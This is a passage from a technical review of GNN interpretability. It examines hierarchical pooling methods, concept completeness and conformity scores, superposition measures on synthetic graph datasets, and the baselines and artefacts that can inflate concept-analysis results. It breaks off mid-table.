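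The HELP paper tests its method on graphs built with a known two-level hierarchy. Small motifs, such as triangles, houses and fully connected pentagons, replace single nodes in a larger motif, and nodes of a different colour separate them. In one example, two triangles, a house and two pentagons form a large house. Each graph's label consists of the large motif and the set of small motifs in it.

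The coloured nodes prevent neighbouring motifs from merging, but they make the hierarchy easy to find. Merging all connected nodes of the ordinary colour would recover every small motif without learning. HELP reached 99.9 percent accuracy on this dataset, and a plain GCN without pooling reached 100 percent. Solving a hierarchical task therefore doesn't require an architecture that merges nodes, and accuracy doesn't show whether the GCN represents the two levels separately.

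### Conformity and completeness

Jürß and colleagues introduced concept conformity to measure how much noise a concept contains. They count how often each distinct subgraph occurs among the pieces assigned to concept $c$ and treat the rare ones as noise:

$$\mathrm{conf}(c) = \frac{1}{o_c} \sum_{j\,:\,o_c^{(j)} \ge t\,o_c} o_c^{(j)}$$

Here $o_c$ is the number of pieces with the concept, $o_c^{(j)}$ is the number that match subgraph $j$, and $t$ is 10 percent. Suppose a concept has 200 pieces: 120 NO₂ groups, 50 NO₂ groups with a carbon atom attached, and 30 pieces that each occur once. Its conformity is 170/200, or 85 percent. Unlike concept purity, conformity accounts for atom types and allows a concept to have several common forms.

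Because of the threshold, ten equally common subgraphs give a conformity of 100 percent, but eleven give 0. A concept that abstracts over many different subgraphs can therefore score low. In another test, HELP had to classify graphs of 6 to 40 nodes as one circle or two. It gave every node the same concept, merged each circle into one node and classified every graph correctly. Jürß and colleagues call this the ideal strategy, but its conformity was 0 because the circles came in so many sizes.

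They compared HELP with GCExplainer, which they applied to a GCN with the same layers but no pooling. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset | HELP: accuracy | Completeness | Conformity | GCN: accuracy | GCExplainer: completeness | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level motifs | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.0 | 73.7 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 16.5 |
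| BBBP (molecules that may enter the brain) | 85.0 | 80.8 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 5.8 |

On Mutagenicity, HELP scores about four points lower than GCExplainer on completeness but 67 points higher on conformity. However, HELP's scores come from the first pooling step, while GCExplainer's come from the last layer. Jürß and colleagues attribute HELP's lower completeness to this difference, since later layers combine the first concepts into more meaningful ones. Their own results don't support that explanation. After the second pooling step, completeness on Mutagenicity falls to 70.8 percent and conformity falls to 63.5 percent, though completeness is still above the 62.1 percent achieved with atom types alone. They suggest that completeness may fall because pooling leaves fewer nodes, so each concept must carry more information.

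The difference in conformity also depends on what counts as an example of a concept. HELP uses the merged piece, while GCExplainer uses a node's entire neighbourhood, which usually includes irrelevant atoms. When Jürß and colleagues used neighbourhoods for HELP too, its conformity on Mutagenicity dropped to 47.5 percent after the first step and 23.3 percent after the second. So more than half of the 67-point advantage comes from showing only the merged nodes. That helps someone reading the concepts, but it doesn't mean the embeddings form cleaner groups.

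### More specific and more general concepts

On the two-level dataset, Jürß and colleagues found that HELP's second-level concepts could be more specific or more general than its first-level ones. "Centre of a house" split into one concept for houses with two connections and another for houses with three, which fits nesting. In another case, several concepts combined into "at least two neighbouring houses", which fits abstraction but not nesting.

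Some groups had no obvious common meaning. For example, one first-level concept contained both the centres of houses and the bodies of pentagons with three connections. The completeness of 100 percent implies that the other concepts in a graph resolve the ambiguity, so these groups needn't harm predictions. But a merged group is an abstraction only if its members share something that matters for the task.

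The evidence for composition is less direct. HELP builds its second-level pieces from first-level ones, but the next layers receive each piece's average embedding, not its concept number. Two pieces with the same concept can have different embeddings, and the network may use that difference. One could test whether it uses the concept itself by replacing each piece's embedding with its cluster's average and checking whether the later concepts and predictions stay the same.

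The chemical examples don't show composition across levels either, because they all come from the first pooling step. On Mutagenicity, Jürß and colleagues identified NO₂ groups, aromatic rings and hydroxy groups. These examples show that HELP can group atoms into structures that chemists recognise, but not that it combines those structures into larger concepts.

### Node, subgraph and graph concepts

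HELP's later layers process only the smaller graph. Magister and colleagues' Subgraph Concept Network instead keeps the original graph and processes it several times, each time emphasizing a different part. The network first computes a concept vector for each node with the scaled softmax of concept distillation. It then gives each node a share in each of $K$ subgraphs, where the user chooses $K$. A separate set of message-passing layers processes each subgraph, with node vectors and edges weighted by these shares.

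The network averages the node vectors in each subgraph and applies the scaled softmax again to get a subgraph concept. A small neural network converts each subgraph concept into an importance score between 0 and 1. Another scaled softmax turns the $K$ scores into the graph concept, which a final layer uses to predict the label.

Four losses shape the subgraphs during training:

- The entropy loss pushes each node towards one subgraph.
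- The connectivity loss favours keeping neighbours together and unconnected nodes apart, and penalises nodes isolated from the rest of their subgraph.
- The utilisation loss favours using all $K$ subgraphs evenly.
- The consistency loss favours putting similar nodes from different graphs into the same subgraph.

The table shows accuracy and the completeness of the concepts at each level, in percent. "Node" refers to concepts that the network computes after processing the subgraphs separately:

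| Dataset | Accuracy | Node | Single subgraph | All subgraphs | All subgraphs plus scores | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 99.4 | 76.0 | 55.9 | 61.6 | 97.6 | 93.6 |
| Grid-House | 89.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 69.8 |
| STARS | 99.1 | 61.5 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 98.1 | 89.1 |
| House-Colour | 99.6 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 80.5 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 76.7 | 72.8 |
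| Reddit-Binary | 91.2 | 70.2 | 56.8 | 59.4 | 88.6 | 86.5 |

The text of the paper gives 97.6 percent for Grid-House, but its results list that score for Grid.

Low completeness is expected for single nodes and subgraphs, because one part of a graph often can't determine its label. It is harder to explain why, on House-Colour, the concept codes of all subgraphs together predict the label no better than guessing. Adding the subgraphs' importance scores raises completeness to 98.3 percent. The network bases its prediction on these scores, so the decision tree then has nearly the same information as the network's last step. Since each importance score depends only on its own subgraph's concept vector, the missing information was probably in continuous values that the codes omit. The high completeness that Magister and colleagues report for subgraph concepts therefore comes mostly from the importance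 scores.

The drawings give better support for the subgraphs. On Grid, one subgraph picks out the attached grid in several graphs, and on STARS, the network separates the stars from the base graph. In one Grid-House example, however, the grid and the house are in the same subgraph although they don't touch, while the other three subgraphs divide up the base graph. The network grouped the nodes that matter for the label but didn't represent the two motifs as separate parts. Magister and colleagues suggest using more subgraphs or a stronger connectivity loss.

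The importance scores don't rank the subgraphs reliably either. In a House-Colour example, the green house that determines the label has the lowest score, 0.03, because nothing in training requires a high score to mean "important".

### A tree of coarser graphs

*From GNNs to Trees* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Tree-like Interpretable Framework (TIF), which repeatedly merges nodes as DiffPool does but adds a choice at each step. It makes several versions of the smaller graph, typically four, by adding different learned adjustments to the cluster shares. A small network called a router then selects one version to use in the next step. The selected graphs form a path from the original graph to the one that TIF classifies, and this path serves as the explanation.

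Yang and colleagues tested TIF on MultipleCycle, a dataset with three nested levels. The top level is a cycle or a chain. Each of its nodes expands into a cycle or another structure, and each node of that structure expands into a triangle, star, trapezoid or cycle. The four classes are pure cycle, pure chain, hybrid cycle and hybrid chain.

In the main example, a large cycle contains, in clockwise order, a cycle, a non-cycle and two more cycles. The router first selects the only one of four candidate graphs that shows this order clearly. At the next step, it selects a smaller graph that shows the large cycle and a trace of the order. This is the closest match between a planted hierarchy and a network's successive levels in the work on these designs. But it is a single, correctly classified graph, and the people interpreting it knew the answer. Soft cluster assignments also connect nearly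 every pair of new nodes to some degree, so whether a drawing shows a cycle depends on which weak edges it leaves out.

TIF's use of several levels added almost nothing to its accuracy on MultipleCycle graphs, even though the dataset was built to have several levels. TIF classified 69.0 percent of the graphs correctly, compared with 68.7 percent for GIP, an earlier method that simplifies each graph only once, and 59.6 percent for a GCN. Yang and colleagues also had a separately trained GNN classify the explanations and used its confidence as a score. TIF scored 87.0 percent and GIP 85.2 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

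Another problem is that the training objective, as printed, minimises the distances between the alternative graphs, although the distance term is meant to keep them diverse. Either the formula has a sign error or the diversity comes from somewhere else.

Yang and colleagues interpret the levels for proteins as functional groups, amino acids and whole proteins, but the data can't support this. In D&D, another protein dataset they use, each node is an amino acid and the average graph has 284 nodes. PROTEINS comes from the same collection but averages only 39 nodes per graph, so its nodes must already be larger than amino acids. Merging them can't produce functional groups, which are smaller than amino acids. The network may have found useful levels in these graphs, but the biological names are Yang and colleagues' interpretation.

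### How much of the hierarchy is discovered?

| Method | Fixed in advance | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPool | Number of levels; maximum number of clusters | Each node's share in each cluster |
| HELP | Number of levels and concepts; only connected nodes merge | Which nodes share a concept, and thus the number, size and shape of the pieces |
| Subgraph Concept Network | Three levels; number of subgraphs | Each node's share in each subgraph; importance scores |
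| TIF | Number of levels; rate of merging; number of alternatives | Cluster shares; adjustments; choice of path |

All four methods return a hierarchy of parts whether or not the data have one, so the existence of levels is never a finding. A match between the parts and known patterns can count as a finding, as can evidence that the network needs those particular parts. HELP leaves the most to be discovered, because the number and shape of its parts can differ from graph to graph.

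DiffPool learns how to group a graph's nodes into clusters, but experiments show that it doesn't necessarily need the learned clusters to perform well. *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes earlier tests in which random cluster assignments performed about as well as the learned ones. According to *State of the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning* (2023), Mesquita and colleagues also found that grouping nodes with no edge between them worked about as well as grouping neighbours. On COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations, Ying and colleagues reached higher accuracy with a fixed graph-clustering algorithm (82.1 percent) than with DiffPool (75.5 percent).

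*The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* replies that pooling nodes into random groups does little harm when the layers before pooling have already detected a small motif. When the task depended on the layers after pooling, damaging the groups lowered accuracy significantly. Random groups are therefore a useful test for HELP, the Subgraph Concept Network and TIF too. If accuracy stays high with random groups of the same size, the network doesn't need the hierarchy in the drawings. Magister and colleagues found a similar case on STARS, where a concept network with DiffPool put all nodes into one cluster and still reached 99.2 percent accuracy.

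*Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Pooling-Induced Substructures* (Sbicego, Dong and Thanou, 2026) tested pooling on graphs whose labels depend on a planted hierarchy. In one dataset, large communities made up of smaller ones form either a ring or a two-sided pattern. DiffPool did no better than the baselines, while two methods that select nodes instead of softly clustering them could perform strongly. The best results came from networks that found groups from the graph's connections and then kept processing the inside of each group. So an architecture with several levels doesn't necessarily find a hierarchy in the data.

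Sbicego and colleagues also looked for hierarchy in common benchmarks by fitting a statistical model of groups within groups. Nearly every graph in the molecule datasets NCI1 and ZINC came out as a single group, while COLLAB and two larger Reddit datasets had richer structure. The molecule result doesn't rule out a chemical hierarchy, because the model uses only the connections between atoms, not their types, and could easily miss an NO₂ group. But it suggests that pooling has little to gain from the overall layout of molecules. It also fits the general observation in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) that a plain sum or mean over all nodes is hard to beat.

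### Does it carry over to ordinary message passing?

These designs are weak evidence about ordinary GNNs, because merging nodes changes what the later layers can compute. A GCN cannot distinguish a pair of triangles from a six-node ring when all nodes have the same features. HELP can, because it turns the triangles into two nodes and the ring into one. On the circle task, the GCN scored 53.5 percent, the same as always giving the more common answer. Merging can also shorten distances by turning a long chain of similar nodes into a single node. Information can then cross the chain in two steps, whereas a GCN needs a layer for every edge.

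The clearest evidence for composition without merging is still the decision trees that Müller and colleagues extract. In the trees for Reddit threads, the second layer's rules refer to states from the first layer. However, the trees come from networks with discrete states, and an ordinary GCN may work differently.

The two-level dataset of Jürß and colleagues would be a good place to test this, since a GCN solves it perfectly and its designers know both levels of motif. Linear probes could show whether the GCN encodes "part of a triangle" in an earlier layer than "part of a large house". That order alone would be weak evidence of a hierarchy, because the large motif also needs a wider receptive field. Removing the information about small motifs from the earlier layer would be a stronger test. If the later layer could then no longer identify the large motif, the GCN would be using the parts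 to recognise the whole. If the later layer could still identify the large motif but not the small ones, the GCN would be recognising the two levels separately.

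## Do different concepts occupy different directions in a layer?

Removing the concept "part of a triangle" from a layer leaves other concepts intact only if it has its own direction. If it shares a direction with "part of a square", removing one also removes the other. Networks often store several concepts in shared directions, which researchers call superposition.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines concepts as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each concept to within a stated error.

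The first condition is about directions, not neurons. Suppose "carbon" has the direction (1, 0) and "on a ring" has (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. A neuron that responds to several concepts is therefore not proof of superposition.

A single coordinate can represent two concepts if the first adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each concept independently occurs in 5 percent of nodes, this decoder reaches an $R^2$ of 0.95. The best linear decoder reaches only 0.5, however rare the concepts are.

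In a 2026 workshop paper, Pertl and colleagues argue that message passing encourages superposition because it mixes the features of many neighbours into a vector of fixed width. An embedding has to represent properties of the node's surroundings as well as the node's own, so it has to store more concepts in the same number of coordinates.

Mixing values from different nodes also makes sharing riskier. In the example above, a single node has both concepts 0.25 percent of the time. If a layer adds the values of a node and four neighbours, both concepts occur somewhere among the five nodes 5.1 percent of the time, and they may cancel.

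### Measuring how much concepts overlap

Pertl and colleagues measure the overlap between probe directions or between class averages and keep a probe only if its AUC is at least 0.60. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random node with the concept higher than a random node without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

The $k$ remaining directions form the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Two measures follow:

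$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \text{superposition index} = \frac{k}{\text{effective rank}}$$

The effective rank estimates how many axes the directions use, and the superposition index gives the number of concepts per axis. A third measure, Welch-normalised overlap (WNO), compares the average squared cosine between pairs of directions, $\overline{\cos^2}$, with two reference values:

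$$\text{WNO} = \frac{\overline{\cos^2} - \mu^2}{1/r - \mu^2}, \qquad \mu^2 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{k-r}{r(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the effective rank, rounded up. Random directions in $r$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/r$, and $\mu^2$ is the lowest possible average, known as the Welch bound. A WNO of 0 therefore means the least possible overlap, 1 means as much as random directions, and higher values mean more. For four concepts, the measures give:

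| Arrangement of the four directions | Effective rank | Superposition index | Average squared cosine | WNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly spread in a plane, 45 degrees apart | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two on one axis, two on a perpendicular axis | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Three on one axis, one on a perpendicular axis | 1.93 | 2.07 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All almost on one axis | just over 1 | almost 4 | almost 1 | almost 4 |

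Pertl and colleagues added WNO because the effective rank ignores the angles between directions. But WNO is based on an average of squared cosines, which can also hide differences. Four evenly spread directions get the same scores as two pairs of identical ones, although direction can't distinguish the concepts within an identical pair. Shi and colleagues also note that arrangements with the least total overlap can have unequal overlaps between pairs. If all four directions are identical, $r$ is 1 and WNO is undefined. Counting the pairs that are nearly parallel, as Pertl and colleagues also do, avoids these problems.

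### PAIRWISE and the width of the layer

In the PAIRWISE dataset, every graph is a chain of 20 nodes, and each node either has one of 16 types or is blank. A graph belongs to class $t$ if two adjacent nodes both have type $t$. Because all the graphs have the same shape, any overlap between classes must come from the node types and the network.

Pertl and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs, GINs and GATs, with 16 runs per setting, and varied the width $d$ of the second layer. For whole graphs, they measured the overlap between the 16 class averages. For nodes, they trained probes to detect whether a node is of type $t$ and whether it is next to a node of type $t$.

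Overlap fell as the layer width $d$ increased, rose again near $d = 16$, and then fell steadily. In Pertl and colleagues' explanation, extra width lets a network both learn more concepts and spread out the ones it already has. They suggest that near $d = 16$ the network uses the extra width mainly for new concepts. Overlap typically peaked when the number of detectable concepts stopped growing and the test loss levelled off.

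The superposition index can rise without the old concepts moving closer together, because it counts only detectable concepts. If a network goes from 12 concepts on 11 effective axes to 16 concepts on 12, the index rises from 1.09 to 1.33 even though the network uses more axes.

At large widths, the class averages had almost the least possible overlap, while the node probes often overlapped about as much as random directions, or more. Pertl and colleagues conclude that the readout largely resolves the superposition that remains in the last node layer. PAIRWISE is weak evidence for this because, besides coming from different layers, the two measurements use different concepts and different ways of finding directions. The WNO calculation also removes a shared direction from the class averages but not from the node probes.

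Averaging in a GCN can also keep the node concepts entangled at any width. In the middle of a chain, each layer averages a node with its two neighbours. After two layers, ignoring the nonlinear function, the node's own type has a weight of 3/9 and each neighbour's type has a weight of 2/9. "Is red" and "is next to red" therefore add different multiples of the same vector to the embedding. Widening the last layer isn't enough to separate them, but a nonlinear function can help.

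### CONJUNCTION and cycles of similar length

The CONJUNCTION dataset tests concepts that depend on the graph's structure. Its graphs contain triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons on separate sets of nodes, joined by random bridges. Each node's only feature is its number of neighbours. A graph gets one label if it has both a triangle and a hexagon, and the other if it has both a square and a pentagon.

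Pertl and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 channels, using 250 random seeds per architecture. The GAT was the GATv2 variant. They then trained node probes for "lies on a cycle of length $\ell$" and graph probes for "contains a cycle of length $\ell$". The table shows the percentage of runs in which directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9:

| Network | Pooling | Nodes: at least one pair | Nodes: all pairs | Graphs: at least one pair |
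|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Mean | 87.8 | 15.1 | 44.9 |
| GCN | Max | 78.8 | 6.7 | 20.2 |
| GAT | Mean | 64.1 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GAT | Max | 63.0 | 0.7 | 12.2 |
| GIN | Mean | 44.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GIN | Max | 41.2 | 0.4 | 9.2 |

No run had every pair of graph-level directions above 0.9. Several of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 250, so some runs were probably left out.

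The nearly parallel pairs were most often triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. The layer has 16 channels for four concepts, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the sharing. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes earlier work in which random initialisation, regularisation and noise aligned several concepts with one neuron early in training, and further training then reinforced the overlap.

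For GNNs, Pertl and colleagues offer a more specific explanation based on walks, which are sequences of steps along edges. Without the nonlinear functions, the embeddings after $L$ layers are approximately

$$H^{(L)} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{L} \tilde A^k X\, \Theta_k$$

where $X$ holds the node features, $\tilde A$ the normalised edge weights and $\Theta_k$ learned weights for walks of length $k$. The diagonal of $\tilde A^k$ corresponds to closed walks, which return to their starting node. Pertl and colleagues argue that detectors for different cycles have to reuse many of the same short closed walks, so similar lengths get similar directions.

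As the unfolding trees show, message passing cannot distinguish walks that return to their starting node from walks that don't. *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?* links some models' embeddings to walks of a specific length from each node, whether or not the walks return to it. *Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power* (2023) notes that message-passing networks cannot count cycles of any length in a graph. The networks in CONJUNCTION must therefore rely on indirect signs, such as where the bridges attach.

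Suppose each cycle has one bridge and the rest of the graph looks the same from every bridge. The node with the bridge has three neighbours, and the other nodes on the cycle have two. From a node next to it on the cycle, the long way round to the node with the bridge takes two steps in a triangle, three in a square, four in a pentagon and five in a hexagon. Three layers carry information only three steps, so this adjacent node gets the same embedding in a pentagon as in a hexagon, whatever the weights. This is true of three of the pentagon's five nodes, namely the one with the bridge and its two neighbours on the cycle.

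When pentagons and hexagons share a direction, the network may therefore lack the information to tell them apart. No decoder could then recover both concepts, so the shared direction would not be superposition as Shi and colleagues define it. Superposition is more plausible for triangles and squares, which three layers can distinguish in this example.

Even then, an AUC of 0.60 is too low a threshold to show that the network distinguished the concepts. Suppose every node lies on one cycle, all four cycle lengths have equally many nodes, and a network separates only short cycles (triangles and squares) from long ones (pentagons and hexagons). A probe for triangles then scores triangle nodes the same as square nodes and above all others, which gives an AUC of (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.83. The other three probes can reach the same AUC on the same axis, so all four concepts would count as detected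 even though the network had learned only one distinction.

This example also suggests another explanation for the rare runs in which all four node directions were nearly parallel. Pertl and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned a general measure of "cycleness". But the absolute cosine ignores the sign, so the shared axis could equally range from short cycles to long ones.

After pooling, the directions matched the task more closely. In GINs with mean pooling, for example, the triangle direction tended to align with the hexagon direction, as the first label requires. The square and pentagon directions were opposite, which Pertl and colleagues say helps the network reject graphs that contain only one of the two. Some networks reached perfect test accuracy even though their node probes overlapped heavily. Pertl and colleagues suggest that the readout uses the size of the embeddings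 or small differences in other coordinates.

### Pooling and lost dimensions

Pertl and colleagues expected max pooling to reduce how much concepts share channels. If triangles and hexagons both raise the same channel, its maximum is high when either is present, so it can't be used to tell whether the graph has both. The network should therefore tend to use separate channels for them.

At node level, the share of runs with a nearly parallel pair fell by nine percentage points for GCNs. It also fell by about one point for GATs and three for GINs, but drops that small are within the variation expected between two sets of 250 runs. At graph level, the share fell by more than half for GCNs but rose from 1.1 to 9.2 percent for GINs.

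They also tested power means, which raise each value to the power $p$, average the results and take the $p$-th root. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. Combining neighbours with a higher $p$ reliably lowered the node-level superposition index. Pooling the whole graph with a higher $p$ helped only when the layer was wide, because in a narrow layer the concepts still had too few dimensions.

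A higher $p$ also aligned concepts with individual channels. When $p$ exceeds 1, training updates are proportional to $|x|^{p-1}$. At $p = 4$, a coordinate with the value 2 gets an update eight times as large as one with the value 1, so large coordinates tend to grow further. Alignment also protects a concept from noise under max pooling. In 16 dimensions, an aligned concept of length 1 has the value 1 on a single channel, while one with a random direction typically has only about 0.25 on each channel, which noise can easily exceed.

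A wide layer can also have too few usable dimensions. In some PAIRWISE runs, the pooled embeddings occupied fewer dimensions than there were concepts, even though accuracy was high. One cause is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a channel is negative for every graph, the ReLU sets it to zero everywhere and the dimension disappears. Replacing the ReLU with LeakyReLU, which only shrinks negative values, made this much less common.

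The training objective can also keep a network from using a new dimension. The directions for three classes in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, so that evidence for one class counts against the other two. Turning one direction towards a new, perpendicular dimension brings its angles with the other two closer to 90 degrees, which weakens this effect. The loss therefore rises at first, even if the extra dimension would eventually help.

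### What this means for neurons, probes and clusters

If two concepts share a channel, a neuron search may return "triangle or square", or no good formula. How often this happens varies by concept, even within one layer. In layer 8 of GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette found no useful neuron for cyclones, but the best neuron for atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) had an F1 score of 0.30, close to the scores of the sparse-autoencoder features. They suggest this is because atmospheric rivers correlate strongly with the amount of water vapour.

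A linear probe may miss concepts that a nonlinear decoder can recover, as in the example with +1 and −1. Two probes that perform well may also use nearly the same direction. If the directions for "triangle" and "square" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, an intervention that moves an embedding one unit along the "triangle" direction also raises the "square" probe's score by 0.9.

The sign of the cosine between two probes is also easy to misread, because probes can point in nearly opposite directions when the concepts' directions are nearly parallel. Suppose two independent concepts have directions with a cosine of +0.9. To read one concept without interference from the other, a probe must be perpendicular to the other's direction, so the two ideal probes have a cosine of −0.9.

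K-means compares positions rather than directions, so it can separate concepts that share an axis if their values differ enough. But it assigns each node to only one cluster, so it can't group a node that is both red and next to a red node by each property separately. A network can therefore have poor node clusters and still make perfect predictions for whole graphs.

### Superposition and depth

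Pertl and colleagues measured node concepts only in the last layer before pooling, so their results don't show how superposition changes with depth. It is hard to find later work that measures how much concept directions overlap in each layer of a GNN. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues probed several layers, but their scores show which properties a probe can decode, not whether the probes share directions.

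The closest evidence concerns the rank of the embeddings. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) measured the effective rank for each type of node in an untrained network. The rank was between 42 and 59 before message passing and fell with every layer, to between 10 and 29 after three. Message passing can therefore reduce the available dimensions even without training. In trained networks, *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) found that a falling rank closely tracks the loss of accuracy in deeper models. But a lower rank forces concepts to share directions only when there are more concepts than dimensions, and ten dimensions are enough to give four cycle lengths separate directions.

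One could repeat Pertl and colleagues' probes and cosine measurements at every layer, with an untrained network for comparison. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use the entropy of sparse-autoencoder activations to estimate how many features a network effectively uses, which requires no labelled concepts. Probe comparisons across layers should include only concepts that every tested layer can encode. Otherwise, pentagons and hexagons might appear to separate in layer 4 only because the receptive field had become large enough to distinguish them.

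## Which findings could be produced by the method of analysis?

A layer's concepts can score well even if the network has learned nothing. On BA-Grid, Magister and colleagues found a completeness of 0.810 in the first layer, but predicting the most common class for every node would be right about 71 percent of the time. The number of clusters, the size of the subgraphs drawn and the random seed can also create or hide differences between layers.

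### Scores that need no concepts

Always answering "base" is right for about 43 percent of nodes in BA-Shapes. Always answering "grid" is right for about 71 percent in BA-Grid, where 720 of the 1,020 nodes belong to grids. The exact figures vary with the choice of test nodes. In the results of Magister and colleagues, several unsuccessful clusterings have identical scores, 0.431 on BA-Shapes and 0.746 on BA-Grid. These are probably the shares of the most common class in their test sets. If so, the first-layer score of 0.810 on BA-Grid is a gain of only about six percentage points.

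When nodes have informative features, the features alone may predict the label. Jürß and colleagues therefore compute "feature completeness" by giving a decision tree the number of nodes with each input feature and no information about edges. This score is 62.1 percent on Mutagenicity and 79.4 percent on BBBP, the dataset of molecules that may enter the brain. Jürß and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline with every completeness score on graphs.

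Graph size can also predict the label. On Reddit-Binary, Magister and Liò's GAT had 48.05 percent accuracy but 68.95 percent completeness, probably because the decision tree was using graph size, as on STARS. The Concept Graph Convolution (CGC) scored 84.45 percent on the same dataset. Measured against the 68.95 percent from graph size rather than against guessing, its gain is about 16 points instead of 34.

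Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain makes datasets easier to compare:

$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{completeness} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

| Dataset and concepts | Baseline | Completeness | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes, k-means, layer 1 | 0.431 (majority class) | 0.612 | 0.32 |
| BA-Grid, k-means, layer 1 | 0.746 (majority class) | 0.810 | 0.25 |
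| Reddit-Binary, CGC, last layer | 0.690 (graph size) | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Mutagenicity, HELP, first pooling step | 0.621 (features) | 0.737 | 0.31 |
| Mutagenicity, GCExplainer, last layer | 0.621 (features) | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| BBBP, HELP, first pooling step | 0.794 (features) | 0.808 | 0.07 |
| BBBP, GCExplainer, last layer | 0.794 (features) | 0.860 | 0.32 |

The first layer scores much higher on BA-Grid than on BA-Shapes only if the baselines aren't subtracted. On BBBP, HELP's concepts add 1.4 points to the score from atom features alone, about as much as HELP's score varies between runs. Jürß and colleagues reply that HELP describes a molecule with fewer concepts than it has atoms, so each concept carries more information. That may make the concepts easier to read, but it doesn't show that they capture structure relevant to the label.

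### What untrained layers already encode

Message passing gathers information about a node's surroundings even with random weights, so a concept found in a trained network may not be a result of training.

*Probing Graph Representations* measures this effect on molecules. Linear probes looked for ten substructures, such as benzene rings, in networks trained to predict an energy gap and in untrained copies. The scores are average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

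| Network | Input features alone | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.844 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| GIN | 0.844 | 0.897 | 0.799 |

The untrained GCN beats the input features by about six points, and training adds about two more. The input features are a strong baseline because they record whether an atom lies on a ring. The trained GIN scored lower than both its untrained copy and the input features. It may have discarded information about the substructures or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

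The scores also changed with depth, rising sharply from the input to the first layer, staying high in the middle layers and falling towards the last, perhaps because the last layers specialise in the training task. The rise in the first layer could come from the architecture rather than from learning. Running the same analysis on every layer of several untrained networks shows how much the architecture contributes to the scores at each depth. If the trained and untrained networks score the same, the probe scores aren't evidence that the trained network learned to encode the property, though it may still use it.

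A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only accompanies the property. To reduce this risk, the same study deleted a substructure from each molecule and compared the embeddings before and after. For the nitro group, a single direction separated the two versions, and a probe trained on them reached an AUC of 0.99. But deleting a nitro group always removes one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, so the direction could represent the mix of atoms rather than their arrangement. A stricter test would replace the nitro group with a nitrite group, which contains the same three atoms in a different order.

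### The number of clusters

Using more clusters can raise completeness even if the concepts are no better. Suppose two labels are equally common and nodes are assigned to groups at random. A classifier that sees the labels of all nodes in a group and predicts the most common one is right for 54 percent of nodes with groups of 100, 69 percent with groups of four, 75 percent with pairs and 100 percent with one node per group.

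Testing on nodes that the classifier didn't see removes this advantage, because each node's random label is independent of the others. But it doesn't remove the effect of $k$ on real clusters. On BA-Shapes, completeness in the last message-passing layer of Magister and colleagues' network rose from 0.810 with five clusters to 0.964 with ten, then fell to 0.956 with fifteen. The rise of 0.154 is larger than the 0.140 difference between the first and second layers at $k = 10$. The final drop amounts to about one test node, and can occur because k-means computes new clusters for each $k$ instead of splitting the previous ones.

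Using the same number of clusters $k$ in every layer also affects the comparison, because a cluster can then split only if others merge. Plotting completeness against $k$ for each layer shows whether a difference between layers depends on the choice of $k$. If one layer scores higher at every $k$, that is better evidence of a difference than a higher score at a single chosen value.

### Drawings that grow by construction

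Magister and Liò draw the neighbourhood around each node one step wider with each layer, so their drawings get larger with depth regardless of what the network has learned. For example, the drawing for a node with three neighbours deep inside the binary tree of Tree-Cycles has 4 nodes for layer 1, 10 for layer 2 and 22 for layer 3. Even if all three layers encoded only "has three neighbours", the drawings would make it look as if a small branching pattern had grown into a large one.

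One can separate the two effects by drawing the same nodes at the same radius for every layer. If the drawings for layers 1 and 3 look alike at a radius of three, the larger pattern was already common among the members of the first concept. If the drawings of a concept's members look more like each other in layer 3 than in layer 1, the grouping has become more specific. Choosing members at random, and from several graphs where possible, gives a fairer picture than choosing those nearest the cluster's centre.

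### What purity leaves out

Concept purity, the average edit distance between a cluster's drawings, also depends on the drawing radius $n$. In a dataset without features, every drawing at radius zero is the same single node, so any clustering has a perfect purity of 0. A comparison that increases the radius with each layer therefore puts later layers at a disadvantage.

Magister and colleagues varied both settings on BA-Shapes and found these average scores:

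| Clusters | $n = 1$ | $n = 2$ | $n = 3$ |
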